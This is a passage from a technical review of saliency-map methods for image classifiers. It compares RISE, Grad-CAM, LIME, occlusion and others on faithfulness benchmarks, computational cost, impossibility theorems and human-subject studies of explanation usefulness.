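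CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, takes its weights from the classifier's last layer. It works only if the network averages its final feature maps just before that layer, which VGG16 doesn't do. c-MWP passes a signal backwards through the network, and units compete for it. RISE easily beat the DeconvNet in all four columns, but on ResNet50 it scored slightly below CAM and c-MWP. The figures for the other methods came from an earlier paper.

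### Opposite results in one industrial audit

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compared RISE with white-box maps on four networks and got nearly opposite results on two datasets. The first dataset contains wafer maps, small images that show which chips on a silicon wafer failed, which the networks sorted into nine defect patterns. The second, MVTec AD, contains photographs of products, which the networks labelled good or defective.

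Grad-CAM produced the maps for three of the networks, and Attention Rollout produced them for the fourth, a vision transformer called ViT-Tiny. Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the output. RISE used 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid for every network.

The insertion and deletion tests both filled missing pixels with zeros. Inserting pixels in one order therefore produces the same images as deleting them in the reverse order, so a random ranking should have equal insertion and deletion areas on average. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gives a number that is zero for chance and higher for better maps:

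| Network | White-box map | Wafers: white-box | Wafers: RISE | Products: white-box | Products: RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention | Grad-CAM | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | −0.04 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| ViT-Tiny | Attention Rollout | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

RISE scored best on all four networks for the wafer images, but three of the competing maps were close to chance. The images were only 64 pixels wide, so Swin-Tiny's Grad-CAM map was just a 2 × 2 grid. The Grad-CAM maps for the two convolutional networks highlighted nearly the same quadrant regardless of the defect. A gradient-based map with higher resolution might have done much better.

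On the product photographs, Grad-CAM clearly beat RISE on all three networks where both were used, and RISE did no better than chance on the two convolutional ones. Finer grids of 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 cells didn't reliably help. Sampling noise could still be a cause, since finer grids need more masks and the audit didn't vary the number of masks. A product with half its surface blacked out may also look defective to the network wherever the real defect is. The score would then barely vary between masks, so RISE's weighted average of them would contain little information about the defect's location.

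For ResNet18 on the product photographs, the deletion and insertion tests favored different methods. Grad-CAM had a much better deletion area than RISE (0.41 against 0.89, where lower is better), but RISE had the better insertion area (0.91 against 0.85, where higher is better).

The audit repeated the wafer deletion test for the white-box maps, replacing deleted pixels with blur instead of zeros. ViT-Tiny, the best of the four with zeros, fell to third, and ResNet18 became the best. RISE wasn't part of this check, so its lead on the wafers is supported only by tests that use the same filler as RISE.

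### Vision transformers

Most other recent comparisons appear in papers that propose a new method. Their authors have a reason to show their own method at its best but no reason to favor one older method over another, so their results for the older methods are more useful than those for their own.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained a network to produce maps with good insertion and deletion areas. They compared it with older methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, averaging the results over black, grey and blurred fillers. The table shows insertion minus deletion for some of the older methods on two vision transformers, with patches 16 and 32 pixels wide:

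| Method | What it uses | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | Seconds per map, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | gradients | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.251 |
| LeGrad | gradients of the attention | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| Bidirectional Attention | attention and gradients | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.254 |
| ViT-CX | perturbed patches | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.860 |
| TIS | removed patches | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1.167 |

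TIS, which drops sets of patches from the transformer's input, was the best of the older methods on both networks, which is good evidence for dropping patches. But ViT-CX, which also perturbs patches, did no better than LeGrad and worse than Bidirectional Attention. So a method's family predicts its result poorly, even on one network. These tables don't include RISE or LIME.

The new method scored 0.53 and 0.48 after three steps of fine-tuning on each image. Its training objective was to do well on these tests, so these scores are weak evidence that its maps are more faithful.

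Schinagl and colleagues then repeated the ViT-B/16 comparison on 5,000 photographs that the network classified confidently, using black as the filler for deletion and blur for insertion. ViT-CX had scored 0.40 against Grad-CAM's 0.21 in the main comparison, but here Grad-CAM scored slightly higher, at 0.50 against 0.49. The network and both methods were the same, so the change must come from the photographs and the fillers.

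Perturbation methods did worse than a gradient-based method in a test on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM build the same kind of map as Grad-CAM, but they weight the feature maps by rerunning the model instead of taking gradients. They scored 0.16 and 0.26, compared with 0.35 for Grad-CAM, and took about 200 times as long.

### Searching for regions

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, studied greedy search. Greedy search starts with a hidden image, reveals whichever region raises the score most, and repeats this until all regions are visible. Their contribution is a way to start the search from a good small set of regions. They divided ImageNet photographs into 64 superpixels and tested two convolutional networks. The results for photographs that the networks classified correctly were:

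| Method | ResNet-101: insertion | ResNet-101: deletion | CLIP RN101: insertion | CLIP RN101: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Greedy search | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

RISE beat the plain gradient on both measures for both networks, and also on two further sets of photographs. We would expect this from tests that hide whole regions. The plain gradient is also a weak baseline, and the tables for these two networks don't include Grad-CAM.

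Greedy search did much better than RISE with about 4,100 runs per image, roughly as many as RISE often uses. But its lead is partly circular, because at each step it picks the region that most improves a score closely related to the insertion score. The new starting sets made little difference on ResNet-101, raising insertion from 0.841 to at most 0.848 and making deletion slightly worse.

Gu and colleagues also tested models that answer yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, using the probability of the answer as the score. For the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, LLaVA-CAM, which uses gradients and activations, had insertion and deletion areas of 0.77. A random ranking would also give equal areas if both tests used the same filler. Greedy search had an insertion area of 0.93 and a deletion area of 0.37. Masking clearly does better here, but two white-box methods are too few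 to show that gradients fail on such models in general.

### Segmentation models

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) compares occlusion on a 14 × 14 grid with two gradient-based methods related to Grad-CAM, using three models and two datasets, SBD and VOC. Each map explains the model's average probability for a class over the pixels inside one object.

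The deletion test replaced the top 20% of the object's pixels with an average colour and recorded the fraction by which the score fell. The insertion test revealed those pixels on a blank image. Stability is the correlation between maps before and after small changes such as noise or a slight blur. The gradient-based method in this table weights each cell of the feature maps separately:

| Measure | Occlusion: SBD | Gradient: SBD | Occlusion: VOC | Gradient: VOC |
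|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion drop | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Insertion gain | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Stability | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Occlusion's win on deletion is unsurprising, because the test closely resembles the method. On insertion, both gradient-based methods beat it. The method that averages gradients over each feature map did best, with gains of 0.28 and 0.12. Sakib and colleagues explain that insertion tends to favour broader maps, so they don't use it as the only basis for a ranking.

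They also removed the highest-ranked pixels outside the object, which ideally leaves the score unchanged. On VOC, the average change was 0.25 for occlusion and 0.98 for the gradient-based method in the table. The gradient-based average is high mostly because of one model, DeepLabV3, where the change was about 2.6. For the other two models, the gradient-based method's change averaged 0.19.

Sakib and colleagues' method combines a gradient map with an occlusion map. It improved the deletion result over the gradient map alone in all 17 runs, but they report that plain occlusion still did better on that measure.

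### Comparisons that don't promote a new map

In the broadest of these comparisons, *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods, including occlusion, RISE and LIME, on eight networks, using the same data and metrics. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and a close variant were the best at pointing to the hand-drawn boxes on most networks, but did poorly on transformers with simplified attention. A comparison with exact object outlines showed that their high scores didn't mean they located objects accurately. One of the faithfulness metrics barely distinguished the methods.

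*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) compared methods on three sets of satellite images. Occlusion had the best average, 0.73, on a faithfulness metric that compares a map's values with the drops in the model's score when pixels are hidden. Occlusion computes its map in a similar way. On the other faithfulness metric, which removes image segments in order of importance, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a reference image backwards through the network) tied for first with 0.61.

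*DocXEval* (2026) tested explanation methods on models that process both the text and the image of a document. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and an attention-based method were the most consistent across all its criteria. KernelSHAP, which like occlusion hides parts of the input, was among the worst at producing simple explanations.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) used black-and-white images for which the correct map was known. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did best on a measure of overlap with the correct map. On a measure that penalises maps for favouring the centre, only LIME and KernelSHAP did noticeably better than a random map. The study links their better scores to the segmentation algorithm quickshift, which separates objects from the background. On such simple images, quickshift can outline an object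 before LIME runs the model, so LIME's advantage may come more from the segmentation than from masking.

### Why the winner changes

Architecture affects Grad-CAM more than it affects masking. Grad-CAM assumes that the classifier computes its output from a spatial grid of features. Most convolutional networks do this, and so does Swin, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid and averages over it at the end. An ordinary vision transformer instead classifies from a separate class token, so the features at each patch position don't necessarily show which patches mattered. This probably explains Grad-CAM's weak results on ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32.

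Masking works with any network architecture, provided the network responds sensibly to incomplete images. Transformers cope well with dropped patches, which may be why TIS did so well, but some convolutional networks respond badly to blacked-out patches.

The comparison also depends on the layer at which the maps are computed. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used ResNet-18 to test maps with a mathematical guarantee of stability. With maps computed at the input layer, deletion lowered the network's confidence fastest for RISE and for LRP, a method that passes relevance backwards through the network, and slowest for Grad-CAM. With maps computed at the final layer, where people normally use Grad-CAM, a single deletion step changed the prediction for most methods.

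Region size can reverse the ranking of saliency maps even when the network stays the same. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME with 1,000 samples and 80 superpixels scored 0.93 in the pointing game, compared with 0.79 for SmoothGrad and 0.56 for the plain gradient. But LIME did worse than both when the researchers removed pixels in the order given by each map. All pixels in a superpixel have the same LIME value, so their order within it is arbitrary, while a gradient map can put the few most sensitive pixels first. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) makes the same point about its own maps, which give one value to each part of a bird. Maps that concentrate on a few sensitive pixels have an advantage in tests that remove individual pixels, but lose it in tests that remove whole regions.

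Based on these results, RISE probably predicts the effect of removing image regions better than the plain gradient does, at least for convolutional classifiers. For ordinary vision transformers, dropping patches seems better than Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients, although the evidence comes mainly from one study of two similar networks. Neither RISE nor Grad-CAM is reliably better than the other. For choosing between them, testing both on a few hundred of the classifier's own images is more informative than any published table.

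### What the maps cost

The typical costs per map are:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient or Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, 14 × 14 grid | 197 | 0 |
| LIME, default settings | 1,000 | 0 |
| Greedy search, 64 regions | about 4,100 | 0 |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | 0 |

A backward pass to the pixels takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) used 64 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and 512 masks for KernelSHAP, so its KernelSHAP maps took about four times as much computation as its SmoothGrad maps. Some of the difference therefore depends on the settings, and a small occlusion grid takes about as much computation as Integrated Gradients with 100 steps.

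Even RISE is fast enough for a single image, but its slowness matters for whole datasets. At the speeds Fel and colleagues measured on ResNet50, RISE would take about seven and a half days on one graphics card to map the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, while Grad-CAM would take under 13 minutes.

Training a network to produce the maps moves most of the computation to the start. Schinagl and colleagues' method takes about four and a half hours to train on four graphics cards for each classifier, and then produces a map in 0.016 seconds. Including training, it takes less total time than TIS after about 14,000 maps.

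For large models, memory can matter more than time. A backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, while a masking method can discard them. On the seven-billion-parameter model LLaVA-v1.5, Gu and colleagues measured a peak of 37 GB for LLaVA-CAM and 94 GB for IGOS++, which uses gradients to optimise a mask. Their own masking method, which searches for a small set of important regions, needed 13 GB and about 165 runs. It took 22 seconds per example, compared with 15 for LLaVA-CAM and 23 for IGOS++. The two gradient-based methods were timed with memory-saving settings that probably slowed them down, but masking was not hundreds of times slower here.

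### When access settles the choice

Masking and other black-box methods are the only option when users can see only a model's inputs and outputs, when the model is a random forest, or when it includes a step without useful derivatives. Some perturbation methods, however, need access to the model's internals. TIS has to drop patches inside the transformer, and Score-CAM needs the network's feature maps, so neither works through an ordinary programming interface.

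Users with full access to the model can combine the two kinds of map. The industrial audit suggests using a fast white-box map in daily work and RISE as an occasional offline check. This makes sense only if RISE works on the model in question. On the product photographs, RISE was at chance for two of the four networks, so a disagreement between RISE and Grad-CAM on those two would have been little evidence about Grad-CAM. Users could detect this problem before relying on RISE by comparing its map with shuffled copies of itself in a deletion test.

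## What can a user conclude about the model from a faithful map?

A faithful perturbation map shows how hiding particular regions of one image changes the model's score for that image. By itself, the map doesn't show whether the model relies on the same features in other images, or how it computes the score. Those conclusions need other evidence, such as edits to many images or experiments on the network's internals.

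### From one image to the whole model

Suppose a map for "wolf" highlights the snow, as in the husky study. The narrowest conclusion is that hiding the snow in this photograph, with this filler, lowers the score. Occlusion measures that drop directly, but LIME and RISE average over many masks, so they can give a region a positive weight even when hiding it alone doesn't change the score. In the OR model, for example, LIME gives B a weight of 0.4, but hiding B alone leaves the score at 0.9. A user can check for this by running the model once more with only the snow hidden.

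One map can't establish that the model relies on snow in wolf photographs generally, because the next photograph may contain different evidence. A map can also miss a feature the model relies on because the image doesn't contain it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch in the training images. The network later misclassified a sheep without the patch as a cow, and the Grad-CAM map of that photograph couldn't show the cause.

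A user can learn more about a model from many maps than from one. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, combine maps over named segments, such as the eyes of Chihuahuas. This can reveal that a model relies on backgrounds or watermarks. SpRAy, a method described in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), clusters the maps of many images to find the model's distinct strategies. According to the same study, test images often contain the same misleading cues as the training images, so high test accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut.

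Collecting more maps wouldn't show how the model reasons, because masking records only the model's outputs. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) explicitly distinguishes the two. It runs the model on an image with a visual cue removed, then uses that run as a reference for intervening on the network layer by layer. This requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals.

### Impossibility results for small changes

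Users often read a map as a guide to what would happen if a feature changed a little, for example whether brightening a pixel would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods can do no better than guessing at this. Their theorem has four premises:

- The method is complete, meaning that its numbers add up to the score minus the average score over the baseline images.
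- The method is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's number depends only on its own function.
- The baseline includes values of the feature outside the small range that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any of a rich set of functions, including ones that follow a few straight lines outside that range. Ordinary ReLU networks are rich enough.

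A user might try to decide from the map alone whether the score rises or falls with the feature. By the theorem, the worst-case probability of a correct answer for rising models and the worst-case probability for falling models add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin already achieves this, because it is right with probability 1/2 in both cases.

An example with one pixel shows why. Let x be the pixel's brightness, which is 0.8 in the image and 0, or black, in the baseline. One model's score is 0.1 + x, so it is 0.1 at the baseline and 0.9 in the image. Another model's score rises from 0.1 at the baseline to 1.0 at x = 0.7, then falls by 0.1 for every further 0.1 of brightness, so it is also 0.9 in the image. A complete method must attribute 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the pixel in both cases, but brightening the pixel to 0.9 raises the first score to 1.0 and lowers the second to 0.8.

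Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem shows only that an explanation fails somewhere. Here the failure is right next to the image being explained.

The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, which KernelSHAP estimates, because both are complete and linear. It doesn't cover LIME or RISE, which are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues list LIME among the methods that lack these properties, and note that nobody has established mathematically when masking methods such as RISE are reliable.

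The one-pixel example still applies to image LIME and occlusion. With a black filler, they test the pixel only at 0 and 0.8, where the two models agree, so both models get the same map. RISE's interpolated masks also test values in between, but none above 0.8, so two models that differ only above 0.8 would have the same RISE map.

The occlusion map is still correct about the effect of hiding the pixel, because both models lose 0.8 when it turns black. The user makes a mistake when they use that number to answer a different question.

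Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks, training ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked how well the maps predicted which way the model's output would change, or whether it would change much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

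The image result is weak evidence about ordinary image LIME, because the version tested added noise to individual pixels rather than hiding regions. It also used only 100 noisy copies for images with hundreds or thousands of input values, so sampling error could explain much of its failure.

The paper's positive result is that users can find out whether the score depends on a feature by querying the model directly, given enough random queries and a known limit on how fast the score can change. In an example with a ten-pixel watermark, about 20,000 queries detect a dependence more than 90% of the time and never report one that isn't there.

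### When is an explanation informative?

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask more generally whether an explanation gives the user any information about the model's predictions on other inputs. Their framework starts with a set F of functions that the model might be, given what the user already knows. Learning the model's prediction for an input x₀ narrows F to F_predict, the functions that give the same prediction there. The explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the functions in F_predict that also get the same explanation.

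Narrowing the set isn't enough to make an explanation informative. It must also rule out some pattern of predictions elsewhere. Formally, draw n random inputs S and compare the predictions that the two sets allow on them. The explanation is informative if

P( F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S ) > 0

For a linear function, the score and gradient at one point determine the whole function. But tiny wiggles can change a function's gradient greatly while barely changing its values. For example, x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its gradient at zero is 11 instead of 1. If such wiggles are possible, any gradient at x₀ is compatible with any predictions at a finite number of other points.

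Günther and colleagues prove similar results for four kinds of explanation. An anchor is a rule that x₀ satisfies, chosen so that most inputs satisfying it get the same label as x₀. Its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get that label. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different label from x₀.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, even with bounded gradients | functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate |
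| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with imperfect precision | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | all continuous functions | functions that change at a limited rate, if the user also learns the counterfactual's score |

The failures all occur because a sufficiently flexible function can satisfy the explanation by changing in places that the sample misses, and still take any values on the sample. Adding any finite number of explanations doesn't help. An anchor with perfect precision or the closest possible counterfactual is informative even for complex functions, because it fixes the label throughout a region.

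The paper covers tabular data and mentions LIME only as a variant of the gradient, but its reasoning also applies to RISE and to LIME on images. Both methods use a finite number of masked images. A model flexible enough to fit any finite set of points can match the scores of all these images and still give any score to a new photograph.

A limit on how fast the score can change lets the user infer something about the scores of nearby images. Suppose the score can change by at most 0.1 when the image moves a distance of 1. If a masked image scores 0.1, every image within a distance of 2 of it must score 0.3 or less. The user has to know this limit, so Günther and colleagues recommend reporting the model's simplicity or robustness along with the explanation.

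The definition can be both too strict and too lenient. It covers only what a user can rule out with certainty, but evidence usually just makes some possibilities less likely, a case Günther and colleagues leave to future work. Trained networks also aren't arbitrary functions, so a map may be good evidence even when it proves nothing. The definition is lenient in that an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts predictions only in a tiny neighbourhood, which may be no use. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still help with exploration and debugging, but they are concerned with legal and safety-critical uses, where people expect to rely on the conclusions.

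### Good predictions, different maps

A model can predict people's judgments well without using the evidence people use. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested whether saliency maps could reveal that evidence. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. They attached a small trainable part to each of six pretrained networks to predict the average rating, and left the rest of the network unchanged. They trained ten versions per network, with different random seeds and splits of the images.

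They made maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a form of occlusion called multiscale pixel masking. LIME used up to 150 superpixels, 1,200 masked copies and a keep probability of 0.7. Multiscale pixel masking centres black squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide on every pixel and averages the drops in the predicted rating.

| Network | Correlation with ratings | Same, after removing image quality | Grad-CAM agreement between versions | LIME agreement between versions |
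|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Versions of the same network had similar maps, but different networks did not. Between different networks, Grad-CAM maps correlated moderately and LIME maps weakly. Pixel-masking maps had an average correlation close to zero, except between the two VGG networks, where it was 0.35.

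The VGG networks also show that a good prediction can rest on the wrong evidence. They were trained on authenticity ratings, but their predictions correlated more strongly with people's ratings of image quality. Once quality was controlled for, their predictions had almost no relationship with authenticity, although their Grad-CAM maps were among the most consistent.

Some of the disagreement between networks may come from the maps themselves. The average R squared of LIME's surrogate was only about 0.44 for some networks and 0.60 at best. Sampling error is probably not the main cause, because LIME's maps agreed well between versions of one network, and the comparison between networks averaged ten maps for each. But those versions shared all their pretrained layers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

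The networks may have used different parts of the image, in which case every map could be faithful to its own network. The study is therefore weak evidence that the maps misdescribe individual models, but much stronger evidence against using one model's map to explain human judgment or another model with similar accuracy.

### Do maps help people predict a model?

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more accurate heat maps help people predict an AI's decisions. The study used artificial time series so that participants couldn't rely on recognising objects. A simulated AI classified each curve by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The heat map either highlighted that stretch or was shifted so that it only partly overlapped the stretch. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's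 decisions on 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the correct stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who named the correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect maps, many people stayed near chance. Of the 23 people in that group who predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, only 12 could name the rule, while nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Confidence was also a poor guide to understanding, since 37% of people at 55% overlap still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

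This is good evidence that a correct map is not enough for understanding, at least for unfamiliar data. It doesn't show how much the maps helped, because every group had them. Photographs might be easier, since people can recognise what a map highlights.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, describes an experiment in which participants studied a few images at a time and then predicted a classifier's output on new ones. During training, some saw attribution maps, some saw no explanation, and some saw maps that highlighted eye-catching areas without using the classifier. This last group predicted less accurately than the group that saw no explanation.

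Better scores on faithfulness tests don't reliably lead to better predictions by people. In their review of earlier image studies, Baer and colleagues report no clear link between the two, and in some datasets the more correct maps went with worse predictions. The methods also differed in how detailed their maps were, so correctness may not have been the cause. In another study, which compared three saliency methods on ImageNet, the best method depended on whether it was judged by people's ratings, their performance on tasks or automatic metrics.

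### Using a map as a hypothesis

A user can still treat a map as a hypothesis and test it on other images. If a map highlights a watermark, for example, the user can add the watermark to images that lack it, remove it from images that have it, and compare the scores. A user could run the same test on the identification codes that LIME found on scanned documents.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a small marker to one corner of the training images of one class and trains a classifier on them. The gradient map peaks in that corner for 96% of marked test images, and the Grad-CAM map does so for all of them. This suggests that the classifier relies on the marker, and a test on images with and without the marker confirms it. Accuracy is 98.0% with the marker and 63.0% without it.

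The maps alone would have left the cause unclear. On unmarked images, Grad-CAM still peaked in the same corner 92% of the time. A user who saw only those maps might conclude that the classifier used the background in that corner. An occlusion map of an unmarked image would probably fail to reveal the marker's effect, because covering the corner doesn't add a marker unless the filler happens to look like one. Placing the marker in a different corner, or a different shape in the same corner, would show whether the marker's position or appearance matters.

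More complicated edits need to be checked themselves. *CPathOGen* (2026), which generates altered microscope images to probe pathology models, first verifies that the generated image contains the requested change. Without this check, an unchanged score could mean either that the model ignores the feature or that the generator never changed it.

Some shortcuts do not appear as a region on a saliency map. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to distinguish real product photographs from AI-generated ones. The detector scored 0.9999 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. Converting the generated test images to WebP lowered the score to 0.7254. The detector had mostly learned the file format. Because the format leaves traces across the whole image, hiding one region at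 a time might not reveal this shortcut.

To fix this, they first converted only the generated training images to WebP. The new detector looked nearly perfect on converted files, but it gave half of the unconverted generated images a probability of 0.0004 or less of being fake, because it had learned to recognise the conversion instead. Giving both classes the same final conversion removed most of this problem, though a third of the images in a later test still crossed the decision threshold under at least one of eight compression histories.
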